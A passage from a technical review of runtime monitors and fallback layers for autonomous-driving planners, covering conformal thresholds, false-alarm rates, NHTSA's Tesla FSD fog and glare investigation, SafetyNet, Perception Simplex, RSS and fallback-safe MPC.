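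These results suggest that a planner can be safer without being much slower, but most come from tests in which phantoms were absent or not counted separately. Phantoms caused most of the harm that detector errors did to PDM-Closed's plans, so they are important to test. Planning with existence probabilities should help if the probabilities are roughly right. But if glare makes a detector assign a 90% probability to a phantom, a planner using the expected-cost rule will brake just as firmly as one using the worst-case rule.

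## How can a vehicle tell that its input has become unreliable?

A runtime monitor estimates how reliable the input or the plan is while the vehicle is driving. It computes a score from its measurements and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. What it measures determines which failures it can detect, and the threshold determines how often it raises a false alarm.

### What monitors measure

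Sensor self-tests are the simplest monitors. A camera or lidar reports its temperature, voltage and error codes, and a timer checks that frames keep arriving. These tests catch a failed sensor, but not fog, glare or a working camera that is misaligned by a degree.

Software can check the image itself for poor quality or blockage. It can estimate sharpness from how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, and a patch that stays the same while the car moves is probably dirt. But a dim night image may still contain everything the planner needs, and a droplet may hide the only traffic light in an otherwise sharp image.

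Other detectors look for unfamiliar input. A common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it only on ordinary driving, so it rebuilds unfamiliar input badly, and the detector uses the size of the error as its measure of unfamiliarity. It can react to faults that engineers didn't anticipate. But it also reacts to harmless novelties, such as a carnival float, and gives no warning when the planner mishandles an ordinary scene.

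A monitor can also look for disagreement between sensors or between successive frames. If the radar tracks a vehicle that the camera doesn't detect, at least one of them is wrong. Likewise, if a lorry 30 m ahead vanishes from one frame to the next, the detections in at least one frame are wrong. These checks miss errors that the sensors share and errors that develop slowly.

For planners that explain their decisions, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for another kind of disagreement, between the explanation and the planned path. Among 100 plans, 9 of them unsafe, some versions of the monitor flagged only 5 or 6 of the unsafe plans and raised 28 to 44 false alarms. Versions that judged the path relative to the lanes did better, but still raised 18 to 38 false alarms. Even when people judged whether the explanation matched the path, only 27% of the plans they flagged were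 unsafe, because many mismatches are harmless. In a second set of 15 unsafe plans, 5 matched their explanations, so no monitor that looks for mismatches could detect them.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj used changes in explanations as a warning that input had become unreliable. They suggest that a car on the road could compare each explanation with the previous one, but they haven't tested this.

Finally, a network can estimate its own uncertainty, as VG-SAF does for its path. Another method trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. This fails when all the copies make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same data.

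### Unusual input and unsafe plans

Detecting unusual input is a different task from detecting an unsafe plan. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) shows the difference using a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a simple formula steers it towards the centreline.

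From one starting position, the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night. In the morning light, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, but at night the marking was too dim to cause this error. An image-quality detector would probably have rated the morning image higher. From other positions, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because darkness hid the real centreline.

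Chakraborty and colleagues calculated from which positions the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds, and trained a classifier to recognise camera images from those positions. When they instead labelled images by the size of the network's error, the labels often didn't match whether the aircraft left the runway. Some large errors were harmless because the steering corrected them later, and some small ones took the aircraft off the runway. Using disagreement among five copies of the network as a warning sign worked no better, because the copies agreed on wrong answers in some dangerous positions and disagreed in some safe ones.

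Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, made a similar comparison for driving. They ran the modular driving system Apollo, with its full perception software, in two situations in CARLA: other cars cutting in on a highway, and an intersection without protected turns. Their monitor reads the messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules over five frames and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. They compared it with an autoencoder that read the same messages. The table gives results per frame, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 5%. Precision is the share of frames with an alarm that were followed by a collision within three seconds.

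| Situation | Unsafe frames (%) | Autoencoder: recall (%) | Autoencoder: precision (%) | Collision monitor: recall (%) | Collision monitor: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3.8 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 48.9 | 21.7 |
| Intersection | 15.3 | 23.4 | 32.6 | 64.8 | 71.1 |

On the highway, the autoencoder did hardly better than random alarms, which would have had a precision of 3.8%. A standard rule based on time to collision caught no unsafe highway frames.

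The comparison favours the collision monitor, because it was trained on crashes in the same two situations, while the autoencoder was trained only on collision-free driving. Cheng and colleagues also didn't damage any sensors. A monitor trained on crashes may not recognise one that begins with a kind of fault missing from its training. A detector of unfamiliar input could still help in that case, so the two types are better used together than as substitutes.

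Even a monitor that predicts collisions directly can fail to notice objects the planner has missed if it relies on the planner's own perception. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested such a monitor on the planner UniAD. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught only 12.5% of UniAD's collisions with objects that UniAD had failed to detect. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 10%. Degraded input typically causes missed objects, so a monitor for degraded input needs some information that doesn't pass through the planner's perception.

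### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Engineers have to decide how high a monitor's score must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing that threshold from past data, with a guarantee about one type of error.

Suppose engineers have 199 recorded moments that led to a failure, none of them used to train the monitor, and want to miss at most 5% of future failures. They rank the 199 scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. If the next failure comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it lands in one of the ten lowest places, and the chance of that is 10/200, or 5%. In general, with $n$ past failures and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank

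$$k=\lfloor \alpha\,(n+1)\rfloor$$

counted from the lowest. The method works for any score, even a poor one. A poor score just forces the threshold so low that the monitor raises many false alarms.

Engineers can instead use safe drives to limit false alarms. With 199 safe drives, for example, they take the highest score from each drive and set the threshold at the tenth-highest of those scores. A new safe drive then has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for whole runs of vision-language-action models, using a threshold that changes during the run. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) limits missed alarms, and counts an alarm as missed unless it comes at least 0.25 seconds before the failure. In tests on 500 simulated flights, the miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit.

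Both guarantees depend on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the order of past and future cases would make no difference. This assumption fails when conditions change. If all 199 failures happened in clear weather, a failure in fog may produce lower scores than any of them, and the 5% limit no longer holds. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the conditions where the car most needs the monitor. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists road visibility among the changes that can make calibration data unrepresentative.

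A change of conditions can make a monitor miss more failures or raise more false alarms, as Chakraborty and colleagues found. They trained and calibrated their monitor on images from three runways in the morning and at night, choosing a threshold that should catch 99.5% of failures. They then tested it in the evening on those three runways and two new ones. At one of the new runways, in clear weather, it caught 98.1% of failures, so it missed 1.9%, almost four times the expected 0.5%. At the other, it caught 99.9% but was right about only 72.3% of images in clear weather, with more than a quarter of all images triggering a false alarm.

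Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration data raised average recall from 99.2% to 99.5%, but also caused more false alarms. Developers could do the same with recordings of fog, but only for the kinds of fog they have recorded.

Sensors also age. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of a two-armed robot, warns that hardware wear and sensor drift gradually shift the data away from the calibration set, and that successive measurements are too closely related to be exchangeable.

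One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) first tests whether new scores still resemble the old ones. If they don't, it switches to a method that keeps adjusting its safety margin to hold the long-run error rate near the target. This suits predictions of where other road users will be, because the car can check each prediction a moment later. It suits a crash monitor less well, because if the car brakes after an alarm and nothing happens, the alarm may have been false or may have prevented a crash. The long-run error rate can also stay near the target even if errors cluster in the first minutes of fog.

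### Why most alarms can be false

Unsafe moments are rare in ordinary driving, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If $p$ is the share of frames that are unsafe, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the precision is

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Under the mildest image noise, changed explanations had a recall of 78.7% and a false-positive rate of 4.1%. Suppose 1% of frames are unsafe and the monitor checks ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour.

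| Frames in one hour | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 283 | 1,461 | 1,744 |
| No alarm | 77 | 34,179 | 34,256 |
| Total | 360 | 35,640 | 36,000 |

Only 283 of the 1,744 frames that trigger an alarm are unsafe, a precision of about 16%. The monitor raises a false alarm in roughly 1,500 frames an hour. The same monitor had a precision of 82% in the original experiment only because a larger share of the plans, 18.8%, counted as unsafe.

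A good planner probably makes unsafe plans in fewer than 1% of frames, because 1% would mean 36 seconds of unsafe planning in every hour. If one frame in 10,000 is unsafe, only about one in 500 of the frames that trigger an alarm is actually unsafe. For half of the alarms to be correct when 1% of frames are unsafe, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 4.1% to 0.8%.

An alarm is more likely to be correct when the car already has other reasons to expect trouble. If 10% of frames in dense fog are unsafe, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 68%. But the monitor performs worse in dense fog. Its measured recall there is 60.0% and its false-positive rate is 10.2%, which would reduce the precision to about 40%.

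### What filtering over time gains

A driver would experience the 1,461 frames with false alarms as a smaller number of longer alarms. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever triggers a false alarm in one frame usually triggers one in the next.

A simple filter raises the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. How much it helps depends on how strongly the frames are correlated. The table compares two cases with the same 4.1% false-positive rate per frame. In the first, each frame is independent of the one before. In the second, a falsely flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so a run of false flags lasts one second on average.

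| Alarmed frames required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent frames | False alarms per hour, correlated frames | Minimum added delay (s) | Distance at 50 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,401 | 146 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 118 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | Almost none | 57 | 0.9 | 12.5 |
| 30 | Almost none | 7 | 2.9 | 40 |

Waiting for three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm removes nearly all false alarms with almost no delay when frames are independent, but only about a fifth of them when frames are correlated. Reducing false alarms to seven an hour with correlated frames takes 30 frames in a row, during which the car travels another 40 m. Even seven an hour would be too many for a system that brakes at every alarm.

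The delays are minimums, because a single missed detection restarts the count. If recall is 78.7% and misses are independent, getting three detections in a row takes about five frames on average. A moving average avoids the restart. The robot study averages its score over 50 measurements and gives recent ones the most weight.

Cheng and colleagues' highway tests suggest that real false alarms more closely resemble the correlated case. Of 75 test runs, 25 ended in a collision. The following numbers of runs with at least one alarm are calculated from the published percentages.

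| Target false-positive rate | Alarmed frames required in a row | Collision runs with an alarm (of 25) | Safe runs with an alarm (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 25 | 42 |
| 5% | 3 | 25 | 39 |
| 1% | 1 | 21 | 30 |
| 1% | 3 | 16 | 19 |

At the 5% setting, requiring alarms in three consecutive frames eliminated alarms in only 3 of the 42 safe runs. If false alarms had been independent from frame to frame, only about 7 safe runs would still have had an alarm. At the 1% setting, the same requirement removed 11 false alarms but also caused the monitor to miss 5 of the 21 collisions it had detected without it.

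Cheng and colleagues report that the monitor detected all 25 highway collisions, with a median warning time of 4.2 seconds. But it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe runs, and any alarm during a run counts as a detection, even one long before the crash. They label frames as unsafe only in the last three seconds before a collision, so at least half of the warnings began on frames labelled safe. Some of the 25 detections may therefore be luck. The intersection results are more convincing. The monitor detected 98 of 99 collisions there, with a median warning time of 2.8 seconds, although three-quarters of those test runs ended in a collision, a far higher share than in real traffic.

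The published figures imply that the highway threshold, chosen for a false-positive rate of 5%, produced a rate of about 7% on the test runs. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold using only 25 other runs from the same simulator. The weather was the same in both sets of runs, so a small calibration set can cause an error of this size on its own.

### The Magdeburg shuttle

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores monitors on safety and availability. A monitor loses points for safety when it misses a perception error, and for availability when it raises a false alarm. Availability matters because a monitor that catches every fault is still useless if its false alarms keep stopping the vehicle.

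Researchers at the University of Magdeburg in Germany faced this trade-off on a real vehicle. The university's press release *KI zieht die Notbremse* (February 2026) describes a system that detects disturbed sensor data and, if in doubt, triggers a safe response such as stopping. The researchers tested parts of it on an EasyMile EZ10, a driverless shuttle with eight lidars and two cameras. According to *AULA-KI*, a project page by the university's research partner ifak, the project was mainly about localisation, which means keeping track of the vehicle's own position.

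The system detected fog very reliably but could compensate for it only to a limited extent. It detected rain and snow and partly corrected for them. It also recognised when plants were blocking the sensors' view, though in places they blocked so much that the shuttle couldn't safely continue. The researchers' main response to severe disturbances was a controlled stop. In extreme conditions, the shuttle sometimes stopped as a precaution, and project leader Christoph Steup said that the system erred on the side of caution.

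The university describes the detection as "very reliable" but gives no recall, false-positive rate or number of unnecessary stops, so the claim is hard to assess. An oversensitive system could detect every disturbance and still stop the shuttle when it didn't need to. The press release calls the cautious stops both a strong scientific result and a clear task for further development. heise online's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that the university has announced no concrete plans for a product.

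### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The largest public case about a monitor of this kind is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. When Tesla began removing radar, it introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA is examining whether that system works.

The agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian while the software was engaged.

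In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Both the driving software and the monitor that was supposed to compensate for it therefore failed.

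The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. The analysis suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

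NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the information needed to judge a monitor. It requested counts of true alarms, false alarms and missed detections for both the old detector and a newer one called "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Frequent false alarms are one possible reason for softening the alert, but the letter doesn't give Tesla's reason. Finally, NHTSA asked what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility,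 and whether those changes increased missed detections.

Tesla had to reply by 12 August 2026 unless it obtained an extension. No reply or other document later than the July letter appears to be public. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March, Tesla didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’*. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but as of the July letter NHTSA had not found a defect.

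We can't tell from the nine crashes how dangerous the system is in fog or glare, because the files don't give the distance it has driven in those conditions. The rate would be one crash per 110,000 miles if it had driven 1 million miles in poor visibility, but one per 11 million if it had driven 100 million. NHTSA has asked for total mileage by driving mode, but that wouldn't separate fog from sunshine. The files also don't show how many drivers received a timely warning and avoided a crash.

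The system is also supervised, so each crash involved a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. NHTSA says the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the software's abilities or that they had to intervene. It also asked Tesla whether public statements, such as Musk's claim that the software "can operate in all conditions", were accurate.

The case is weaker evidence about learned planners in particular, because some of the crashes may have involved an older planner. The fatal crash happened before Tesla widely released its end-to-end planner in 2024, and NHTSA has asked which software version each car was running. A late warning is still a problem for the driver whichever planner the car uses.

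## How does a fallback layer check and replace a learned plan?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle needs another plan to follow. A fallback layer is a separate component that checks each learned plan and replaces it when a check fails. It can stop many bad plans, but only if it has information about the hazard, which degraded sensors may not provide.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers described the basic design for a fallback layer in the 1990s and called it the Simplex architecture. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Perception Simplex* that it has three parts: a capable but unproven controller that normally runs the system, a simpler backup that engineers can verify, and a rule that switches to the backup when the capable controller puts the system at risk. A second copy of the capable controller wouldn't work as the backup, because it would contain the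 same design errors.

The simple controller only has to keep the vehicle safe, for example by braking in its lane, but the layer has to switch to it while that is still possible. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33.3 m to stop. If the layer checks a new plan every 0.1 seconds, it has to reject any plan that would leave the car less than 33.3 m to stop at the next check. It therefore has to act 2 m earlier, because the car travels that far between checks.

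### SafetyNet

In 2021, engineers at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, tried this arrangement on the streets of San Francisco. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe a neural network that learned to plan from 300 hours of human driving. It received a list of detected road users, a detailed map, the state of the traffic lights and the route. A rule-based fallback layer then put each of its plans through three groups of checks:

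- Feasibility: can the car physically follow the path? The layer limited acceleration, curvature, steering and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), using values from vehicle tests.
- Legality: does the path run a red light or stop sign, ignore another vehicle's right of way, or leave the drivable surface?
- Collision: does the path overlap with the predicted position of another road user, or come too close in distance or time?

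If a plan passed every check, the car followed it unchanged. If it failed one, the layer generated a set of simple paths along the lane, which held a speed, held a distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these candidates $\tau^i$ and chose the one closest to the learned plan $\bar\tau$:

$$\tau=\arg\min_{\tau^i}\lVert\bar\tau-\tau^i\rVert_2$$

Suppose the learned plan would take the car 12, 24 and 36 m forward after one, two and three seconds, bringing it too close to a bus. One candidate replacement slows the car so that it covers 10, 20 and 30 m, and another is an emergency stop that covers 9, 12 and 12 m. Both pass the checks. The first differs from the learned plan by $\sqrt{2^2+4^2+6^2}\approx 7.5$ m and the second by 27 m, so the layer chooses the gentler slowdown because it is closer to the learned plan.

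Choosing the permitted path closest to the network's plan avoids needless emergency stops, but it can also retain any errors in the plan that the checks allow. If the network's plan is too fast for the fog, the closest permitted path will also tend to be fast.

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in closed-loop simulation, using 80 hours of recorded driving that the network hadn't trained on.

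| Events per 1,000 miles | Learned planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive behaviour | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The car's behaviour counted as passive when it was more than 5 m/s slower than the recorded human driver and behind the human's position. Vitelli and colleagues consider the increase in passive behaviour a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions. The remaining 4.6 collisions amount to one every 217 miles, although the test counted coming within 5 cm of an obstacle or road edge as a collision.

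With the fallback layer, collisions were close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving, which had many more collisions without it. Most of the safety in this test therefore came from the rules rather than from what the networks had learned.

The rejected plans also showed that the network cut corners, treated buses as if they were about as long as cars, and sometimes failed to give way to oncoming vehicles near traffic lights. Vitelli and colleagues blame this last error on the artificial shifts in the car's position that they had added in training to teach the network to recover from deviations.

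The fallback layer also failed in one simulation. The car was already close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the substitute path left too little room between the two vehicles. The layer had no limit on how close the car could drive to the line, and it made little allowance for errors in the predicted paths of other vehicles.

In the road test, the car drove more than 150 miles with human safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the collision rate found in simulation, a 150-mile drive would have 0.7 collisions on average, and about half of such drives would have none. The road test was therefore too short to confirm the simulated rate.

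### When the checker has the same blind spot

We can learn almost nothing about missed objects from the 95% reduction, because the simulation replayed the perception system's output from real drives. If the system had missed a pedestrian, she was missing from the simulation too, so the simulated car couldn't hit her.

A fallback layer that uses the same scene model as the planner cannot catch an object missing from that model. Suppose a low sun hides a cyclist crossing the road 40 m ahead, and the detector reports an empty lane. The learned planner continues at 50 km/h. The fallback layer finds that the path is feasible and legal and doesn't overlap the predicted position of any detected object, so it approves the plan. The car drives towards the cyclist even though the planner and the fallback layer have both worked as designed.

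A similar problem arises when the checker and the planner share predictions. A checker that used Uber's predictions before the Tempe crash would have approved the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, even though the scene model included the pedestrian.

Some newer designs have the same limitation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, use one network to produce both the path and a map of obstacles. A safety controller then adjusts the path by adding a penalty for being near each obstacle:

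$$F=\sum_i\frac{K_i}{\Delta x_i^2/a_i^2+\Delta y_i^2/b_i^2}$$

Here $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta y_i$ are the distances to obstacle $i$ along its length and width, $a_i$ and $b_i$ reflect its size, and $K_i$ is larger for pedestrians and cyclists. If the network misses a pedestrian, the sum has no term to push the path away from her. If the network detects her but plans a bad path around her, the controller can still correct it. This helps when degraded input impairs the network's planning more than its detection.

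### Checking against raw sensor data

Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with published investigation reports, including the Tempe crash. In the other three, the driving system hadn't detected a lorry, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. They therefore built Perception Simplex, a fallback layer that receives sensor data through its own channel.

In their system, the open-source software Apollo drives the car. Alongside it, a simple algorithm processes the raw lidar scan without a neural network. For each vertical column of laser returns, it calculates the slope from one point to the next, starting nearest the car. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks an obstacle. It doesn't classify the obstacle, because the car has to avoid it whatever it is.

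The layer then checks whether Apollo's list includes each of these obstacles. If one is missing and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the layer brakes. Once Apollo detects the obstacle, the layer releases the brakes, even if Apollo's plan leads to a collision, because the layer is too simple to determine when a collision is the better option. For example, Bansal and colleagues note that hitting a deer may be better than causing a crash with another vehicle.

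Because the algorithm is purely geometric, engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. For the simulated car, detection of an obstacle 0.75 m tall is guaranteed only within about 21 m. The researchers calculated that the layer could therefore always prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle of that height at speeds up to 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). The calculation allows 0.01 seconds for computing, but the layer's slowest measured run took nearly 0.05 seconds. Using the longer time lowers the speed limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s.

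The researchers then deleted the vehicle ahead from Apollo's list in simulation. Below the speed limit, the car avoided a collision in every case where a car that braked from the first moment also avoided one.

The researchers also tested the lidar algorithm on 16 real scenes from a public Waymo dataset, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. After inspecting each one, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, which left no real misses. However, the same obstacles recur from frame to frame, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests, and all 16 scenes were recorded in clear weather.

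The guarantee mostly fails in fog, because it assumes that every laser pulse that hits something solid returns a measurable echo. Bansal and colleagues suggest dividing the assumed range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog, so a lidar with a 100 m range would be left with 1 m in dense fog. The fog measurements described earlier suggest that this is too pessimistic, but the measured ranges were still too short for city speeds. A raw lidar check is still a good defence against glare, darkness and detector mistakes.

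Radar could do the same job in fog, although it may confuse a bridge with a stopped vehicle. Another option is an independent emergency brake with its own sensor and computer, which brakes when a collision is close, regardless of the planned path. The Volvo system that Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash is an example. Such a brake has to act late to avoid braking hard for obstacles that aren't there. If it shares the planner's front camera, it is only partly independent.

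| What the checker relies on | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's scene model | Bad paths around detected objects | Any object missing from the scene model |
| Raw lidar data | Solid objects that the detector missed | Objects in dense fog, red lights |
| An emergency brake with its own radar | Vehicles ahead in fog, glare or darkness | Hazards that require early slowing or steering |
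| A second perception and planning system | Errors specific to the first system | Errors with a shared cause, such as slush over all sensors |

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker also needs a rule for the minimum safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, says RSS aims to provide rules that make collision avoidance a mathematical theorem for any car that follows them.

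For a car that is following another, RSS sets the minimum distance at

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during the response time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

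Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a_{\text{acc}}$ = 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 6 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 m. If the gap falls below this, the rear car has to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never runs into the car ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't brake harder than $b_{\max}$ or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) works through this rule and the one for cars approaching each other head-on in a formal model.

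The required distance depends heavily on the assumed values. If the rear car had to allow for a front car that could stop instantly, the distance would rise to 47 m, which is hard to keep in normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. On a wet road where the rear car can count on only 4 m/s² of braking, it needs 40 m, so a car that doesn't detect the wet surface will keep a gap 18 m too short.

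The theorem applies to the true positions and speeds of the cars, but the software has only estimates. If the scene model puts the front car's speed at 20 m/s when it is really 15 m/s, the self-driving car will keep a distance of 22 m when it needs 33 m. If the front car is missing from the scene model, the software doesn't calculate a distance to it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this problem and propose three sensing subsystems based on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem has a probability of at most $p$ of missing a real danger, and the same for reporting a false one, the probability of either mistake in the vote is at most

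$$6\,c\,p^2$$

where $c$ is how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would if they were independent. With $p=10^{-5}$ per hour and $c=1$, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets their target of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that developers could test each subsystem for about 100,000 hours instead of testing the whole system for a billion.

This works only if $c$ stays small. In the earlier example, where slush caused a tenth of the failures of both a camera and a radar, $c$ was about 11. But the rarer the failures, the more a shared cause matters. If each subsystem fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, two subsystems fail together with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the target. In the fog-chamber tests, lidars lost real targets. This contradicts the argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that cameras and lidar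 rarely make the same mistake in fog because cameras miss objects while lidar reports false ones.

### Fallback-Safe model predictive control

SafetyNet and RSS both need a usable scene model when they intervene. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller for vehicles that may have to finish a manoeuvre without one. The controller builds on model predictive control (MPC), which calculates the best series of actions over the next few seconds, carries out the first, and then recalculates.

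Let $x$ be the vehicle's true state, such as its position and heading, and $\hat x$ the estimate from perception. Engineers first decide which estimation errors they can accept:

$$e=x-\hat x,\qquad \mathcal{E}=\{e:\lVert Ae\rVert_\infty\le\alpha\}$$

The matrix $A$ and the bound $\alpha$ set a limit on each type of error, for instance 1.3 m in position and 7° in heading. The controller keeps a margin to allow for errors within these limits, which form the set $\mathcal{E}$. Any error outside $\mathcal{E}$ is a perception fault. If engineers choose a larger $\mathcal{E}$, the vehicle uses the fallback less often but drives more cautiously all the time.

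Engineers also define a recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R$. These are states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely using only the measurements that still work. For an aircraft taxiing on an empty runway, standing still is such a state. At every step, the controller then calculates a normal plan $u$ and a fallback plan $u^F$ that satisfy

$$\mathcal{R}_k\subseteq\mathcal{X}\ \ (k=0,\dots,T),\qquad \mathcal{R}_{T+1}\subseteq\mathcal{X}_R,\qquad u_0=u_0^F$$

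$\mathcal{R}_k$ contains every state the vehicle could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given any acceptable estimation error and any disturbance, such as wind, within known limits. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of safe states. The fallback plan must therefore keep the vehicle safe throughout and bring it to the recovery set under all of these errors and disturbances. The two plans must also start with the same action. If the monitor detects a fault after that action, the vehicle is already one step into a valid fallback plan and doesn't have to make a new one from bad data.

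Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 m/s, and its plan is to keep that speed in case the light changes. The car plans in 0.5-second steps, can brake at 6 m/s², and allows an error of up to 2 m in its distance to the stop line. Braking to a stop takes 18.75 m.

- Perception puts the line 30 m away, so it is at least 28 m away. One more step at 15 m/s would leave at least 20.5 m. The car can still stop in that distance without its cameras, so the controller allows the step.
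- Half a second later, the estimate is 22.5 m. Another step at 15 m/s could leave as little as 13 m, so the controller has to start braking now, even though perception is working normally.

Now suppose the first estimate was wrong by 6 m and the line was only 24 m away. This is a perception fault, and the monitor must detect it to trigger the fallback plan. If it doesn't, the car holds its speed for the first step, has 16.5 m left, and stops more than 2 m past the line even if it then brakes fully.

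Sinha and colleagues first tested the controller on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor. When the drone's vision failed during a landing, it flew back up to a safe height, while a controller without a fallback plan crashed. In another test, the drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback plan only after the fault landed on the road.

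They then simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway, using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. During a run, rain or snow could set in and ruin the network's estimates. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs, using a form of conformal prediction, and tested it on another 900. With an allowed risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the monitor triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have failed without it, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary.

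For a whole run, Sinha and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{safe})\ \ge\ 1-\delta-\frac{1}{n+1}-D$$

where $\delta$ is the risk that engineers allow, $n$ is the number of calibration runs in which a fault occurred, and $D$ measures how much faults in use differ from those in calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\delta$ = 5%, 49 faults and identical conditions, the guarantee is 93%. That is useful in research but far too low for a car, and limiting the risk to one in a million would take about a million recorded faults. $D$ is also unknown in practice, and an unfamiliar kind of fog could make it large enough to void the guarantee.

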